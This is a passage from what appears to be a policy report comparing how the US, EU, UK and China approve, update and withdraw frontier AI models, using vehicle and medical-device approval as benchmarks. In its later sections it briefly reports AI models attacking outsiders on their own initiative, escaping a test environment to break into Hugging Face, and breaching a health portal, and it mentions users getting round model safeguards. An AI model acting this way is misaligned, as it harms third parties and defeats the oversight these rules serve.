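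Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 off the market prevented very little, because an attacker could have used one of the others. But the comparison comes from Anthropic, which wanted Fable 5 back on the market, and the government has not published its own.

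Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

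As far as Anthropic's account shows, the repair did not change the model's weights, so an approval defined by the weights would not have captured the change that the government had been negotiating about.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

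OpenAI complied on 26 June. It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. In its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it notified the government without needing approval.

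OpenAI added that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from the people who defend computer networks. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. That put it below the company's critical threshold. The government had not published a threshold.

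CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and the public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*), but he didn't say what they were. He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

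Both American interventions delayed general access by less than the month assumed in the earlier worked example. Officials can review models more quickly when they have only one or two to examine and concentrate on a single kind of danger.

### The August framework and the September accord

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, so only companies that might take part would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that smaller laboratories were unhappy. A small developer that hasn't seen the framework can't plan for it, and may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

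On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, according to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

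The accord's audit is closer to the audits of carmakers' update procedures than to a crash test, because the auditor examines how a company controls its models. But an AI developer that fails has to explain the failure to its own board, whereas a carmaker that fails can't get approval for a vehicle.

### Whether the American system was licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It says the president had decided, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later wasn't really voluntary. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have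 been legitimate, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of any check on the action. It wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review.

The administration rejects this description. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official said in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The official said the clause in the June order rules out mandatory licensing.

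That clause only stops anyone from treating one section of the order as authority for a licence, so both sides read too much into it. It does not forbid licensing under other laws or conflict with the export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed under separate powers. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he announced that "a license is no longer required" to export or transfer the two models. The controls had therefore literally required a licence for 18 days, though for access by foreigners rather than for release itself.

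GPT-5.6 is the harder case. Nobody has pointed to a legal order that would have stopped OpenAI from launching on 26 June. But the company had just seen a competitor lose its two newest products overnight, so a request from the same government carried more weight than it would have in May. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for those weeks. It is less clearly right for the period after August, because outsiders don't know whether the unpublished framework lets a developer launch when officials object. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) instead used "shadow AI policy" to describe a series of interventions without clear rules.

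### Britain's access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release with developers' permission, and it helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the Telegraph, the Trump administration asked American developers in 2026 to stop sharing new models with the institute before launch, but had dropped the request by 11 October. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented. The administration had apparently tried to stop another country from testing models before launch, whereas the UN vehicle agreement requires countries to accept each other's tests.

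In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), with separate headings for legal powers to access models, safety evidence before release, a power to stop a model, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

The UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He mainly argued that the United States and China develop nearly all frontier models, so a British law alone would achieve little and might leave the country without access to them (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

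Carmakers accept British approval because they want to sell cars in Britain, and AI developers want British customers too. But an AI developer can easily block one country's users and add them later, so it would lose less by delaying a British launch than a carmaker would by withdrawing a car. A developer's threat to delay is therefore credible, at least if Britain imposes a demanding test that no other country shares. Yet British access is not assured even without such a test. British customers lost Fable 5 in June because of a letter from Washington, although no British law required it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, predicts that episodes like this will push other countries toward building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese.

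### Comparison with vehicle approval

| | European vehicle approval | Chinese registration | American reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | yes | yes, in a national standard | no |
| Named tests | yes, with procedures and pass marks | yes, but officials can add their own questions | a classified test of hacking ability |
| Deadlines | for many steps, though not for every decision to approve | 30 working days for the related algorithm filing | up to 30 days' access, with no date for a decision |
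| Reasons | required for decisions against a manufacturer | required when papers are incomplete | no specific reasons in the letter of 12 June |
| Appeal | national remedies, which the authority must explain | general administrative law | no enforceable rights under the June order |

China's system resembles vehicle approval more closely in form. A provider can read the standard, build its question banks and estimate its chance of passing before it applies. The resemblance weakens once officials ask their own questions. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company who said its model had failed the first review for reasons that weren't very clear. The company consulted its peers, guessed at the problem and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. The company could in principle have challenged the decision, but companies have good reason not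 to challenge an office whose approval they will need for later products.

A developer in the United States has even less to rely on. Anthropic gave the government access before launch and still lost Fable 5 three days after releasing it. A European authority that acts against an approved car has to give its reasons. Anthropic would have found it hard to challenge the decision in court, because the American export control statute exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies.

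One reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers could otherwise train their models on them. That doesn't justify hiding what kinds of ability the test measures, what result triggers a restriction, or how long officials have to decide. The Chinese standard publishes most of this while keeping the actual questions unseen by the model.

### Why the record reveals little about safety

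The CAC publishes the services it registers but not the applications it rejects, so outsiders can't calculate the rejection rate. If Chinese chatbots rarely produce forbidden political content, the tests have probably helped, along with keyword lists and the fear of punishment. But evidence of effective censorship would be almost no evidence that a similar review would catch a model that could attack a power grid.

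The American record consists of two prominent cases within a month. Neither shows what difference the restrictions made, because nobody knows what people would have done with Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July, or with an unrestricted GPT-5.6 in the last days of June. A summer without incidents would have been only weak evidence that the reviews worked, and there was a serious incident. Mythos 5 attacked an outsider during the British institute's July test, within weeks of the government's decision to lift the controls. The institute had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that the new filter failed. The June negotiations were about whether users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. A model that attacks outsiders on its own initiative is a different problem, which better filters against users might never reveal.

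OpenAI may hold the most useful evidence on whether the review worked. If the "many changes" to GPT-5.6 fixed serious weaknesses that the company had missed, the review did what supporters of approval hope for. If they were minor adjustments to satisfy officials, the review mostly just delayed the release by two weeks. OpenAI and CAISI could settle the question by publishing a list of the changes.

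## How AI laws and proposals handle approval, changes and withdrawal

Officials reviewed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 without published criteria. Written rules and proposals do exist, but they differ on which models to cover, who tests them, who can block a release, which changes need new tests and who can order a withdrawal.

As of early December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires approval before a developer releases a frontier model. The EU can act against a model already on the market, and California requires developers to publish information. Stricter rules are still only proposals. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei called for slower development in September.

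### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

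The act identifies these advanced models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model well before release. The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than others above the threshold, and the Commission can add models below it.

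The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must also reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a certificate before release. The European Union requires headlamps to be approved before sale, but it lets a developer decide for itself whether a frontier model is safe enough to release, which is closer to how the United States regulates car safety.

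A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail to these rules. A developer that signs it promises to send a report on each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, by the time of release. In the report, the developer gives the test results, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and states what would make that reasoning fail. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, but a developer can go ahead without them if it searches properly and finds none who are qualified.

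If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a short interim report at release and the full one up to 15 working days later, when the public may already have been using the model for three weeks. The office doesn't have to approve either report. Companies that haven't signed the code of practice must show in some other way that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

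The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office's first formal step, on 24 August, was only to send developers requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, calls the earlier supervision very cooperative.

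The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small team for an industry that releases models so often. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Vehicle law similarly sets a separate deadline for types approved under older rules.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report summarising their risk assessment whenever they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law gives nobody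 the power to stop a release, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 is therefore a disclosure law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the approach behind it, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They hope this evidence will help lawmakers write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

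American carmakers certify their own cars, but they have to meet a standard written by someone else. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise the developer for not following it. A developer could therefore comply by promising little, although it would have to publish those promises.

### Four proposals for stricter control

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is an early design for AI approval based on how the FAA certifies aircraft. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) examines clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic released its own framework together with Amodei's June essay. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines five principles for legislation.

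| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador, 2024 | those above a large compute threshold | the developer, with checks by the regulator | training and release |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | the most capable | CAISI | nothing |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | those above 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | the developer, with a review by an independent evaluator | release |
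| Amodei, November 2026 | those of companies at or near the frontier | the government or licensed outside testers | release and internal training |

In Salvador's scheme, a developer needs permission before it starts training. It must describe the model, predict how the model's abilities will develop and show that agreed security measures are in place. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating how the developer may deploy it and what safety work must continue afterwards.

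This design covers thefts and accidents that happen before release, which a check at the end of development would miss. But it depends on a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each. Salvador named both among the main challenges in 2024, and both remain unsolved. The evidence for the FAA as a model is also weaker than *Certified Safe* suggests. Salvador points out that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, but that count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, whose design the FAA had approved.

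OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released to the public. CAISI could recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This isn't approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because the regulator would have no veto.

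Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. That seems better, since officials still couldn't delay a release forever. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the main constraint to be the cost of hiring experts whom AI companies also want. The blueprint would also cancel state laws such as SB 53. If Congress did that before CAISI had working test methods, there would be a period with neither the state laws nor a working federal test.

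The duty to publish would still be useful. If it had applied in the summer of 2026, OpenAI would have had to disclose what CAISI found in GPT-5.6 and how the company responded.

Anthropic's framework would let the government block a dangerous model or deter its release with fines, which would be based on worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The company also proposes safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and says governments could start with a lighter version. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

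By November, Amodei wanted the law to reach into training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as at release.
- Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
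- A significantly more capable model would have to wait before helping to build the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Vehicle approval has no equivalent wait, because cars aren't used to design later cars. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits and that states should mostly be free to go further. Keeping liability alongside regulation fits Shavell's finding that the two generally work better together.

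David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If the rules apply only near the frontier, as Parekh says, most of those models would be exempt. The objection is stronger for a company that is about to reach the frontier, because it would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Khan makes the same point about OpenAI's blueprint. But exempting small models could also exempt some that people can download and alter, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about such models.

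Other critics think Amodei offers far too little. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude after AI starts to improve itself. Over those generations, 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while the waits Amodei wants in law would add up to between 12 and 18 months, a much more serious delay.

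### Updates by the original developer

Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat anything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under the code of practice, the question is then whether the reasoning in the developer's last report still holds. The code's examples of changes that could undermine that reasoning include further training, new tools and more computing time per answer. Serious incidents and evidence that the original tests were unreliable can also undermine it.

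If the developer plans such a change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

This is a better rule than comparing fingerprints of the weights, because it also covers changes that don't alter the weights. It works much like the vehicle rules on software updates and has the same weakness. The developer is the first to assess a change and could underestimate it, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

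The code offers a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer must be able to say three things about the new model:

- It creates no materially different way of causing serious harm.
- It scores no higher on quick, relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- It has no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk.

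The older model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself. This prevents a developer from making a series of small changes that add up to a model very different from any it has tested. A model that qualifies can skip the outside evaluators and the six-monthly updates.

This is reasonable for a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model, but riskier for a retrained model with the same abilities. The benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, and fine-tuning experiments have produced models that scored identically on a short test but had quite different rates of deception. The third condition doesn't help much either, because a developer won't know of a difference it hasn't looked for.

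The American texts are vaguer about how much a model must change before new requirements apply. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but gives no numerical threshold for what counts as substantial. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for retesting later versions but leaves the government to set them.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

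Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 3 million tokens, roughly the length of 25 novels:

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

One third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the company has used about half a millionth of the amount that would make it a provider. The table shows the same calculation for larger changes to this model.

| Change | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
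|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00005% |
| Restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out | 300 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.005% |
| Extensive training in a new language | 100 billion | 6 × 10²² | 1.8% |
| Continued training on a vast new collection | 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 108% |

The second row uses the amount of biology text that O'Brien and colleagues trained their much smaller models on. A larger model might need more, but the company could use 18,000 times as much and still stay below the threshold.

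The rule rightly treats a company as a developer if it uses an open-weight model to build something close to a new one. But the rule covers almost none of the changes that the fine-tuning experiments showed to be dangerous, and it does not cover new tools or instructions.

The threshold rises with the size of the original model, so someone could make a larger change to a more powerful model without becoming its provider. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than three times the amount that makes a new model count as a systemic risk.

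The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Its approach spares the many businesses that fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and a company can check whether it reaches the threshold with one multiplication. Under vehicle type approval, however, a converter that alters a van's brakes has to get them approved again, however little work the alteration took. Under the one-third rule, a company could train away a model's refusals to help with biological weapons and have no duties as the provider of that model if the training stayed below the threshold.

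### Approving planned changes in advance

American medical-device law's approach to updates might suit AI better. A device maker normally has to submit a new application to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application.

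FDA guidance divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second sets out how the maker will develop and test each change, including the pass marks. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

A company might make software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the software on images from them. The plan might say which images the company will use and require the new version to find at least 90% of the strokes in a test set that wasn't used in training. If a version finds only 88%, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it needs a new application.

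The AI Act similarly covers high-risk systems, such as some medical and recruitment software, that keep learning after sale. They don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment included. But the EU has postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into products that other laws already regulate.

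A plan of this kind could cover many routine changes to a hosted AI model. The developer might promise that any new filter will block at least as many attacks as the old one on a hidden set of prompts. Before moving the model to a new type of chip, the developer could check that its next-word probabilities stay nearly the same. An authority would examine the method once instead of reviewing every update, and the developer could still make urgent repairs overnight.

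Retraining the model is harder to plan for. The stroke software has one job, so testing that job detects most of what could go wrong. The fixed tests in a general-purpose model's plan could easily miss that the model had become more deceptive or more willing to help an attacker, just as Anthropic's first tests missed the effect of its length limit in Claude Code.

An authority could reduce this problem by requiring a wide range of tests, adding some that the developer hasn't seen, and making each plan expire after a year. It should probably exclude from these plans any change meant to improve hacking or other dangerous abilities. A plan would still bind only the developer that agreed to it, so it wouldn't cover other people who alter open weights.

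### Ordering a withdrawal

Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, lists the Commission's powers in order: demanding information under Article 91, evaluating the model under Article 92, requiring corrective measures under Article 93 and imposing fines under Article 101.

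The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. Unlike the fines on carmakers, it doesn't depend on the number of faulty units. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Anthropic had much less protection when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June.

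No American law, including SB 53, gives an authority a general power to withdraw an unsafe AI model. OpenAI's blueprint relies instead on disclosure and on liability after harm. Khan notes that Anthropic's framework would let the government reverse a release as well as block it. Even a strong withdrawal power would do little about open weights people have already downloaded.

An authority also has to find out that something has gone wrong. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and the code sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

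These duties have gaps because of how the laws define an incident. The European definition requires serious consequences, such as a death, major damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI agent that breaks into a government website and does little damage may not qualify.

According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. The company hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of the Australian health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason, and wants a broader reading of the reporting duty and stronger incentives for voluntary reports.

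In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (reported by 高). American carmakers have to report a safety defect even if it hasn't hurt anyone. A comparable rule for AI would have covered all three incidents.
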